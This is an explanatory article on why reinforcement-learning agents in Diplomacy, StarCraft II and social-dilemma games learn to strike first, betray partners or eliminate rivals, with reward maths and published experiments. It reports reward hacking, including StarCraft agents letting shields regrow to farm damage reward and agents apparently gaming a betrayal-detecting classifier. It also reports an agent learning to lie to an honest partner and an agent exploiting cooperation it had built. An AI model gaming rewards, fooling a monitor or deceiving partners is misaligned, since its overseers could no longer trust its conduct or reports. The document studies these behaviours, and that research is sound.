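# Aggression and betrayal learned by reinforcement-learning agents in strategy games

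## What do these agents learn from, and what counts as aggression or betrayal?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for how things went, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Researchers have used RL to train agents (programs that choose their own actions) for strategy games about armies and territory: the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II, and simulators of military operations. Several of these agents play at least as well as good human players. Some also attack first, or turn on a partner that had been helping them. They may have learned this behaviour from being trained to win, but it may also come from the games, which reward conquest whoever plays them, or from people, since many of the agents began by copying human players, who often betray each other in Diplomacy.

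### Reward, policy and return

At each step of a game the agent observes a state (in a board game, the position), takes an action, and receives a reward, a single number from a scoring rule that the designers wrote. The agent's policy, written π, is its learned rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, so the sum becomes the discounted return:

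$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward t steps from now. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight a reward loses with each step of delay.

Murphy's small example is a column of three squares with an exit at each end. The only reward is 1, for stepping through the bottom exit. With a discount factor γ of 0, only the square beside that exit has any value, because only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.9, the squares are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in order of distance from the exit, and the best policy is to walk straight to it. With γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the total reward, so an agent in the middle square has no reason to prefer the direct route. Designers choose γ, just as they choose the reward. An agent with γ below 1 will prefer an early win to a late one even if the reward includes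 nothing for speed, so discounting may be part of why such an agent rushes its opponent.

A state's value, V(s), is the expected return from that state. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and following the policy afterwards. Many learning algorithms use the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is called the advantage. An action that does better than the agent's usual play in that position has a positive advantage, and the algorithm makes it more probable. The algorithm doesn't account for promises or harm separately, so if breaking a promise has a positive advantage, the agent becomes more likely to break it.

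Training is outcome-only when the reward depends on the game's result or score, with no term for honesty, restraint or likeness to human play. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long game gives the algorithm little feedback, so designers often add intermediate rewards, such as points for each unit destroyed. This practice, called reward shaping, can in principle leave the best policy unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Ng and colleagues with showing this for "potential-based" shaping, in which each state s is assigned a number Φ(s) and a move from s to s′ earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent loses when Φ falls what it gained when Φ rose, so it cannot gain by cycling through the same states.

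Many shaped rewards lack that property. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a benchmark of small StarCraft II battles. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, and the agents lost no reward when that happened, so they learned to leave those units alive, let the shields recover, and damage them again.

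RL can start from a policy learned by imitation instead of from random play. Imitation learning trains a policy to predict what human players did in recorded games, without using a reward. For opponents, designers often use self-play, in which the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Human-regularised RL combines imitation with RL by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent's policy π differs from the human policy π_human. The penalty is usually β·D(π‖π_human), where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two sets of action probabilities differ and β sets the penalty's weight. The method is ordinary RL when β is zero and close to pure imitation when β is very large.

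### Games with and without allies

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero, so one agent's reward is exactly the other's loss, as the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts it. Chess and one-against-one matches of StarCraft II are examples. An agent can be aggressive in these games, but it can't betray its opponent because the two have no basis for an alliance. Any deal that made one player better off would make the other worse off by the same amount, so the other would refuse it.

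In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so alliances can be useful. Diplomacy is the standard example. Its seven players compete for a fixed amount of territory, but any two can both gain at the expense of a third. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) uses Diplomacy for its experiments because the fully competitive two-player games behind most of AI's successes don't involve alliances or negotiation.

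An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) uses this definition for the two-player case. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play guarantees the best result a player can be sure of against any opponent. With more players, this guarantee no longer holds, because the others can gang up. An equilibrium also doesn't have to be good for anyone. Two neighbours who each keep an army on their common border might both do better by sending those armies elsewhere, but each keeps its army there because withdrawing alone would invite an invasion.

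### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players take the parts of Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. A player can maintain one unit (an army or a fleet) for each centre it owns. A player who reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins alone. Otherwise the survivors can agree to a draw, as they did in about 60% of the human games that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) gathered for *No Press Diplomacy*.

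Players write their orders in secret, all orders take effect at once, and there are no dice. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Every unit has the same strength and an attack fails if the two sides are equal, so a lone unit cannot push out another. It needs the support of a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength. The supporting unit may belong to a different player. For example, an English army in Belgium can drive a German army out of the Ruhr if a French army in Burgundy supports it. A player short of units therefore depends on neighbours, and a neighbour can promise support and then order something else.

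In press Diplomacy, the players talk before each round of orders, mostly in private, and nothing they say is binding. In no-press Diplomacy, also known as gunboat, they are not allowed to talk, but they still signal through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody threatens.

### Counting attacks and betrayals in a game log

Because orders are machine-readable, the log of a Diplomacy game gives a fairly good record of who helped or attacked whom. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games this way. They counted an act as hostile if one player invaded another's territory or supported the other's enemy. They left out "bounces", where two units try to enter the same empty province and neither gets in, because allies sometimes arrange these to keep the province empty. By this definition, a first strike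 is the earliest hostile act between two players.

A preemptive attack is a narrower category, in which a player attacks because it expects to be attacked or end up in a worse position if it waits. Logs do not record expectations, so a count of first strikes gives only an upper limit on the number of preemptive attacks. With a trained agent, researchers can learn more by replaying the position many times with the attack removed from the agent's orders. They can then count how often the target attacks within, say, two seasons, or how often the agent loses centres. If neither happens much, the first strike was opportunism. Where replays are impossible, as with human opponents, a rougher sign of preemption is that the target had moved units up to the shared border in the previous season.

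Published measures of betrayal differ in which events they count. Niculae and colleagues define it by players' actions, starting with a friendship, which requires at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support, spread over at least three seasons, with no gap of more than five seasons between acts. A betrayal occurs when such a friendship ends in at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer is whoever commits the first. The measure doesn't use messages, so it also works in no-press games. Among human players, a friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, and pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more still had a 23% chance of betrayal.

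Kramár and colleagues count an action as a deviation if it breaks an accepted agreement. Each agreement is a contract between two agents that lists the actions each of them may still take. Their "Peace" contract, for example, rules out moving into a province the partner occupies, entering or holding a supply centre the partner owns, and helping anyone else do either. This measure is exact, but it works only for agents that negotiate in a formal language.

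In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to ordinary English. They trained a parser to extract the moves that players promise in their messages, then checked these against the players' final orders and counted each missing move as a broken commitment. The parser makes mistakes, and the measure is broad by design. For example, Germany breaks a commitment if it agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark to hold off France without telling England. A mistake in writing the orders also counts. Wongkamjan and colleagues track lies separately, by asking the human players to label messages.

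Germany's move to Denmark is only a deviation, not aggression. Betrayal is a hostile act against a player with whom the attacker has either an agreement in force or an established pattern of mutual help. A player who attacks another after four seasons of mutual help has betrayed them, even if neither ever promised anything.

Total elimination, which means destroying all of an opponent's forces or removing the opponent from the game, is the easiest of the three to count. In Diplomacy, the log shows it when a player's units and centres reach zero. A solo winner with 18 centres can leave 16 to the others, so winning does not require eliminating anyone. The same count would reveal very little about an agent in a game that is won by destroying the enemy.

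### Required, copied or learned

Suppose an agent does one of these things often. There are three places the behaviour could have come from.

An agent may attack because the rules or the reward require it. Diplomacy starts with 12 neutral centres, and every player owns three centres except Russia, which has four. A player who peacefully collected all the neutral centres would hold 15 or 16, short of the 18 needed to win alone. A solo win therefore requires taking centres from other players, so a Diplomacy agent's attacks are not in themselves evidence that it learned a preference for aggression. The reward also explains why some StarCraft agents let shields regrow, although it led them to spare enemies they could have destroyed.

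Researchers can detect this cause by running the same game under a different reward. Diplomacy suits this test because its tournaments score draws in different ways. Some divide the points equally among the survivors. With 34 points and four survivors, each gets 8.5, and if three of them eliminate the fourth, each gets about 11.3, however small the victim was. Other tournaments divide the points by centres owned, so eliminating a player with one centre gains a single point for whoever takes it. If an agent pursues weak players under equal shares and mostly ignores them under the other rule, the scoring explains the eliminations.

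The agent may instead have copied the behaviour from human games. Dharna and colleagues give a likely instance from Cicero, a Meta agent that negotiates in English. After a move that its ally would resent, Cicero quite often opened the next round of talks with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, suspected that this came from the training data, where people often write it after a silence. Comparing the same agent before and after RL would help test this explanation. If the policy that only imitates people already betrays its partners at the same rate in the same positions, RL did not add anything. Paquette and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for cooperation because they trained their agent, DipNet, first on human games and then by self-play.

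The remaining category is behaviour that the agent found as a means to winning. In these cases, the reward depends only on the result, the agent could have won in other ways, and the behaviour appears or grows during RL. Zijlstra described a possible example from a no-press game against Diplodocus, another Meta agent. Playing Italy, Diplodocus moved into one of his Austrian home centres early on, which players usually read as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that didn't need support. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it is one player's memory of one game. The designers had also trained Diplodocus with a good deal of human data, so a purely imitative policy might have done the same. Replaying that position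 thousands of times, with and without the RL stage, would settle whether RL produced the behaviour.

Mixed cases are probably common. RL that starts from an imitating policy explores strategies close to human play, and it can amplify a human habit that happens to win. Murphy reports a similar view of language models, that RL seems to bring out reasoning patterns already in their training text. Training another agent with no human data would help separate the effects of imitation from those of RL.

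An agent's resemblance to human players is weak evidence that it learned from them. Kramár and colleagues built an agent that keeps its agreements for most of the game and breaks one late, much as people do, but they tuned the timing of the break only to win more games. They suggest that Diplomacy itself makes late betrayal effective for both people and programs.

The learning algorithm also affects whether agents defect. Dharna and colleagues studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side does better in any single round by defecting, or refusing to cooperate. They report that agents trained independently of each other kept defecting. Agents whose algorithm accounted for how their opponent was learning settled on tit-for-tat, cooperating first and defecting only against a player who had defected on them. A comparison between rewards, or between an agent before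 and after RL, therefore has to hold the algorithm fixed.

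## When does maximising reward make attack or betrayal pay?

Independently trained agents kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is also the simplest game for working out when betrayal earns more reward than cooperation. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3 (R, the reward for mutual cooperation). If both defect, each scores 1 (P, the punishment for mutual defection). If only one defects, the defector scores 5 (T, the temptation to defect) and the other player scores 0 (S, the sucker's payoff).

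### Betraying a partner

Playing many rounds gives the players something to lose. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever. If the agent always cooperates, it collects R in every round, so its discounted return is R/(1 − γ). If it defects straight away, it collects T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \ge T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}$$

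Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

$$\gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and betraying is worth 14. With γ = 0.3, betraying earns more reward, because it is worth about 5.4 and cooperating about 4.3.

This assumes that the victim can retaliate at full strength, but in a war game it often can't. A Diplomacy player who takes two of an ally's supply centres also deprives the ally of two units. If the betrayer can expect a payoff of 2.5 per round afterwards instead of 1, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it can expect 3 or more, no discount factor makes cooperation the better choice.

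The argument also fails when the players know which round is last. Neither can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. In the round before, each player expects defection in the last round whatever happens now, so again they have nothing to lose by defecting. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It doesn't apply if there might always be another round, because the chance of continuing plays the same part as γ. Dam (2026) makes a similar point in *First Attack, Final Offensive* about agents that value destroying others' capacity to fight: once they know which step is the last, they lose nothing by striking in it. A fixed final year therefore gives an agent trained on outcomes a reason to betray late, as Kramár and colleagues' Learned Deviator does in Diplomacy.

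A discount factor above the threshold makes lasting cooperation possible, but agents may still fail to learn it. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however patient the two players are, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

### Striking first out of fear

Preemption needs different payoffs, because a preemptive attacker would prefer peace if it could trust its rival not to attack. The table gives one player's scores in such a game, and the rival's scores are symmetric.

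| | Rival stays peaceful | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. Staying peaceful earns an average reward of 4(1 − p), and striking earns 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p, so striking is better when p is more than one half. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, so two identical agents could settle on either, depending on what each has learned to expect from the other.

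Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the same payoffs for the Stag Hunt, a standard game in which players defect only out of fear. They define fear as P being greater than S, so that defecting is better against a defector, and greed as T being greater than R. The prisoner's dilemma has both. When fear is the only motive, striking pays if

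$$p > \frac{R-T}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

R − T is the reward an agent loses by attacking a peaceful rival, and P − S is the reward it gains by striking a rival that strikes too. If S falls from 0 to −10, the threshold drops from 50% to about 8%, and an agent does best by attacking even when its rival is very probably peaceful. If mutual war becomes nearly as bad as being attacked without striking (P = 0.1, S = 0), the threshold rises to 91%.

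Whoever writes a scenario can therefore decide in advance whether attacking pays. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which puts language models in simulated nuclear crises, includes one scenario in which intelligence agencies report "with high confidence" that the enemy is about to launch, and the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". This sets p high and S about as low as it can go. A model that strikes first in this scenario is acting on the payoffs it was given, so the strike would be weak evidence of a learned preference for aggression.

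Deterrence works by making a first strike unlikely to succeed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this with a chance π that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers damage D, and it pays a cost I either way. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With I = 1, D = 10 and π = 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 12. If π drops to 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 100. The paper contrasts this with a race to build artificial general intelligence, where it assumes the loser could not retaliate.

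Each side's estimate of p also depends on what it thinks the other side expects. *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) models civilisations that are unsure of each other's intentions and could develop weapons to eliminate each other. It finds that reasoning about the other side's beliefs reinforces the Hobbesian trap, in which two sides that would both prefer peace attack out of mutual fear.

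With more than two players, there is a further reason to hold back. As *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* notes, someone who attacks first exposes themselves as especially dangerous, and so as the person others should eliminate first. Dam proves a theorem about this kind of risk, for an agent that can't be sure it has seen everyone nearby. The agent has located one neighbour, which it can strike, work with or leave alone, and it wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. Suppose that one course gives it m more expected steps than another if no unseen agent acts, and that it doesn't know either course to be fatal. The first course stays better, whatever else the agent believes about the unseen agents, exactly when it puts the chance that any of them acts at no more than

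$$\frac{m}{m + a(n-1)}$$

Here a is the agent's chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, and n is the number of steps after the first (at least 2).

In Dam's worked example, the neighbour is certain to attack in every later step, and each attack has a 99% chance of destroying the agent. The agent's own strike succeeds 90% of the time, and a is 0.9. Over two later steps, striking gives 2.63 expected steps and doing nothing gives 1.91, so m is about 0.72 and the threshold is 0.445. Over 200 later steps, the threshold falls to 0.039. The threshold is below one half for every course of action, so even against a known aggressor, an argument for striking first that assumes nothing about bystanders fails if there is an even chance that one of them will act. The theorem is useful for checking arguments for first strikes, but it doesn't predict what agents learn. It also has little bearing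 on Diplomacy, where every player knows who the other six are.

### Fighting over apples

Leibo and colleagues tested whether agents would learn to attack when attacks earn no points. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid for 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam at the other. An agent that is hit twice leaves the game for a set time, but neither agent gains or loses points for the hit. The agents learned to estimate Q(s, a) with neural networks, treated each other as part of the environment, and had no human games to copy.

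After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often when apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples grew back quickly or the rival soon returned. When the rate of firing changed during training, it almost always went up. The agents were not rewarded for firing itself or shown human examples of it, so they must have learned it as a way to get apples. However, the designers had supplied both the weapon and the shortage.

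Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones to estimate the payoffs. Most of the settings that posed a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, with both greed and fear as motives to attack. Greed was the prospect of having all the apples. Fear arose because an agent that never fires back is never alone with the apples, while two agents that both fire take turns. The rate of firing doesn't show which motive is behind an attack. Pairing a trained agent with a rival that has visibly lost its beam could separate the two, since any attacks that continued would not be defensive.

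Patience had the opposite effect to the one in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with a higher discount factor (γ) attacked more, probably because an attack takes time now and brings in apples later. Suppose an agent gives up half an apple per step for five steps while it takes aim, then gains an extra half apple per step for the 25 steps its rival is away. With γ = 0.8, the discounted loss is 1.7 apples and the discounted gain is 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the loss is 2.5 and the gain is 10.6. Patience therefore favours cooperation when an attack would bring retaliation later, but it favours attack when the gains come later, as they may in combat games. When apples were so plentiful that one agent couldn't pick them all, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

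Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both score if they are close together when one of them catches it. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by difficulty, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples and hunting in a pair is harder than hunting alone. A more capable learner seems to get better at whichever skill is harder, so these results give no reason to expect capability alone to make agents more or less aggressive. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience attacked less in Gathering, because the extra experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming.

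In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave a larger group of agents a resource that they could destroy. An apple in their game has a 10% chance of regrowing at each step if more than four other apples are close by, and a 1% chance if there are one or two. If there are none, it never regrows during that game. An agent hit by a beam is out of the game for 25 steps, again with no points for the hit.

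Training passed through three stages. For about 900 games, the agents got better at finding apples and stopped firing, since it gained them nothing. They then became so efficient that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples per game as when they had moved at random. From about game 1,500, they learned to fire at rivals to keep them off the last few apples. Over time they fired even when apples were more plentiful, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because so many agents were out of the game at any moment that the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam the agents fired, the agents often used up the apples before the game ended.

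Fighting helped the group here, but only as a crude substitute for restraint. Late in training, an agent did better by firing, however many others fired, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire. But the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not fire.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than they did. When all of them could fire but walls made some areas easy to defend, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time. On one map, where the apples in one area grew faster, the others never caught up.

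### Lying to an honest partner

Agents in these apple games can't make promises or tell each other anything. Pittaras (2022), in *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal*, built a game in which two agents, Alice and Bob, rely on each other's messages. Each searches for food in a small world of its own that only the other can see, so each needs directions from the other. Food that Bob fails to find may turn up in Alice's world in a later round, which gives Alice a reason to mislead him. But misleading him can also hurt Alice, because an agent that misses a meal gets hungry, and hunger adds noise to the directions it sends.

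Pittaras trained only one agent, Alice, for 100,000 steps, and set the other, Bob, to tell the truth. Alice increasingly sent Bob to squares with no food, and earned more reward per step than he did. The reward had no term for honesty and Alice had no human examples to learn from, so reinforcement learning produced the behaviour.

But the result arises largely because Bob can't decide to stop helping, however often Alice misleads him, and the noise from hunger is her only penalty. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner like that would let a defector collect T in every round, so betrayal would yield more reward than cooperation at any discount factor. The experiment is also preliminary, and it counts any message that points to an empty square as a betrayal, so it comes closer to counting lies than broken alliances.

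Pittaras tried to train agents not to lie by using the output of a betrayal classifier as a penalty. The classifier used 33 features of play, such as each agent's hunger and past rewards. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 68%, against 49% for a baseline that guessed. The penalty did not work well. The agents appeared to exploit the classifier, lowering their betrayal scores to nearly zero, probably because the features did not capture deception precisely enough.

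### Learners that anticipate each other

Changing the learning algorithm can produce cooperation without changing the reward. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for cooperating, −2 each for defecting, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim. These payoffs again give a threshold of 0.5, and γ was 0.96, so cooperation could be sustained. But pairs of "naive" learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost constant defection. A naive learner treats its opponent's policy as fixed. Early in training the opponent doesn't yet punish defection, so both agents learn to defect before either has learned to retaliate.

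The LOLA method takes the opponent's learning into account. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two policies, a naive agent adjusts θ₁ to raise its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the predicted change from the opponent's next learning step. It can then learn to retaliate because retaliation teaches the opponent to cooperate. Over 50 training runs, the share of tit-for-tat play was 81.0% for pairs of LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive pairs, and the LOLA agents averaged −1.06. When the LOLA agents had to estimate these effects from samples of play, their share of tit-for-tat fell to 66.4%.

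LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. Willi, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, describe the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. This error can lead to very low scores in Chicken, a game that political scientists use as a model of nuclear brinkmanship. Two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point to the other, and if neither swerves, both lose 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that a LOLA agent averaged 0.94 against a naive learner by threatening to go straight, but that two LOLA agents threatened each other and averaged −85.96.

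Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, plans further ahead by treating the opponent's whole course of learning (100 updates in these experiments) as one long game. It learns by trial and error which policy to play at each stage, and doesn't need access to the opponent's learning rule. The table gives average scores per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection scores −2.

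| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated. It then switched between open defection and something close to extortion, in which the victim still does best by cooperating but the extortioner takes most of the gain. The learner adjusted too slowly and ended up worse off than if both had always defected. This is fairly close to betrayal in the ordinary sense, because M-FOS built up the cooperation that it later exploited. Two M-FOS agents, which could each shape the other, mostly settled on tit-for-tat after a training schedule that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents.

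The result against LOLA is less certain than it appears in the table, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score. The −0.73 came from a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidate policies. With PPO, a standard RL algorithm, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is close to the scores for mutual cooperation.

In the Coin Game, an agent scores 1 for any coin it picks up, and its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. In Lu and colleagues' results, M-FOS scored 44.26 and its PPO partner scored −24.62, a total of about 20, while two M-FOS agents together scored about 41. The PPO partner learned to leave M-FOS's coins alone more often, and M-FOS took advantage of this. These results don't support the claim in the survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that M-FOS guides a PPO partner "toward socially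 optimal cooperation".

### A dislike of inequality

Designers can also change the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, subtracted a penalty for unequal scores, following a model of human behaviour from economics. For agent i among N agents with scores r, the reward becomes

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

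The α term works like envy, growing when other agents are ahead, while the β term works like guilt, growing when the agent is ahead of them. Because agents score at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which points count for less as they get older.

They tested five agents in two games. Harvest is much like the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, except that the beam imposes a fine, taking 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. One envious agent was enough to stop the group from stripping the map of apples. With α = 5, the envious agent's reward falls by 1.25 for each point by which another agent is ahead, so wiping out a 20-point lead removes a penalty of 25, far more than the 1 point lost by using the beam. Agents that over-harvested pulled ahead, drew fines and learned to hold back. The apples survived, but the group lost a huge part of its score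 to the fines.

The other game, Cleanup, requires someone to leave the apples and clear waste from a river, or no apples grow. Envy didn't help there, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. Guilt did help. When all five agents in a group had the guilt term, two regularly cleaned and the group's return was high. But nearly every agent needed the term, because selfish agents could easily exploit those that had it. In both games, the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty.

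The envy term also produced attacks that gained the attacker nothing in the game. In a small test, two agents were placed in separate rooms. One started with twice as many apples, and the other had a button that destroyed any apples its neighbour hadn't yet eaten. Envious agents learned to press the button even though it brought them no apples, while selfish agents left it alone.

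## Did StarCraft agents learn to attack early and destroy everything?

An agent could score well in the apple games without attacking anyone, but not in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. In the usual one-on-one match, a player loses when it has no buildings left, so the paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) lists eliminating all of the opponent's buildings as the last step in winning. People usually concede earlier, once they see they can't recover.

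An agent that destroys its opponent's base is doing what the rules require, as a chess program does when it gives checkmate. Better evidence that an agent had learned to prefer destruction would be behaviour that isn't needed to win, such as chasing fleeing units while the last enemy building stands undefended. DeepMind's publications on AlphaStar, the best-known StarCraft II agent, don't report measurements of such behaviour. Researchers could also change the objective with the game's map editor, which can create new scenarios (TigerClaw, a military scenario, runs in StarCraft II).

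Training an agent to win doesn't guarantee that it learns to fight. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents without human replays against the easiest built-in opponent. Games that reached 30 minutes counted as draws. Some agents received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. None of them won a game, and the best one avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's range. Other agents received the game's running score, which rises when a player mines resources and falls when the player loses units or buildings. Most of these agents kept their first workers mining and built nothing. Their reward explains why they didn't attack, since destroying the enemy adds nothing to that score.

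Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from the benchmark of small StarCraft II battles. In early experiments without shaped rewards, the agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them fairly competently. All these agents were poor players, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a skilled agent would do. But it does show that training on outcomes reinforces whatever first raises the reward, which may not be an attack.

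### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

AlphaStar was the first agent to reach Grandmaster, StarCraft II's top league, and ranked above 99.8% of human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

The StarCraft agents began as a neural network trained to imitate people by predicting what players did in 971,000 recorded games, all from the top 22% of players. For each game, the researchers also summarized the player's strategy as z, which records the first 20 units and buildings in order and everything built during the game. The network usually received z as an input, so it learned many different styles of play instead of an average of them. After further training on 16,000 wins by very strong players, the imitating agent ranked above 84% of human players, before any reinforcement learning.

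In the RL stage, this version of AlphaStar received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. An early win was worth no more than a late one, so an incentive to win quickly can't explain any early attacks it made.

Two further terms encouraged the agent to play like humans. In some games, a main agent received the z of a randomly chosen human game and a bonus for building the same things in a similar order. The agent was also penalised for departing from the imitating policy, as in other human-regularised RL. AlphaStar was therefore trained on more than wins and losses. Some of the human games contained rushes, which are attacks made in the first few minutes, before the opponent has much defence. When z came from one of those games, the bonus rewarded the agent for constructing the buildings a rush needs, but not for the attack itself.

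The agents trained against each other in what DeepMind calls a league. It had three main agents (one for each of the game's three races, Terran, Zerg and Protoss), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Over 44 days, the researchers regularly saved frozen copies of these agents as extra opponents, almost 900 in all. A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against frozen copies. It met copy B with probability

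$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where $x_B$ is the share of games the agent wins against B, the sum runs over all the copies, and p sets how strongly the schedule favours hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are only three copies, which the agent beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 71% of these games against the copy that usually beats it and about 1% against the one it usually beats. If the hardest copy wins by rushing, the agent will face that rush again and again until it learns to stop it. The remaining 15% of games were mostly against past exploiters and old main agents that the agent had forgotten how to beat.

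Main exploiters trained only against the three main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the researchers added a copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitating policy. League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar* (October 2019) compares exploiters to practice partners who help a friend improve by exposing the friend's flaws and don't need to beat everyone else.

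### Why the rushes faded

The main evidence about AlphaStar's rushes comes from an earlier version, which beat two professional players 5–0 each in December 2018. It played only Protoss, on a single map, after 14 days of league training. According to DeepMind's first *AlphaStar* post (January 2019), agents early in this league favoured "cheesy" strategies such as very quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. Photon Cannons are gun turrets, which a rushing player builds next to the enemy's base. Dark Templars are invisible to an opponent who hasn't prepared a way to detect them. Both attacks are risky because the attacker falls behind if they fail.

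As training went on, new strategies beat these rushes, and the agents dropped them. Some agents trained extra workers to build a stronger economy. Others sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. Raiding workers is still an attack, so the agents had given up one kind of early aggression without becoming peaceful. DeepMind doesn't say how many rushes there were or on which day they faded.

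Vinyals and colleagues don't count rushes in the later paper either. They report that exploiters could quickly find "specialist strategies" that were open to counterattack. They don't classify these strategies, but some were probably rushes, since a rush is a good way to punish an agent that neglects its early defence.

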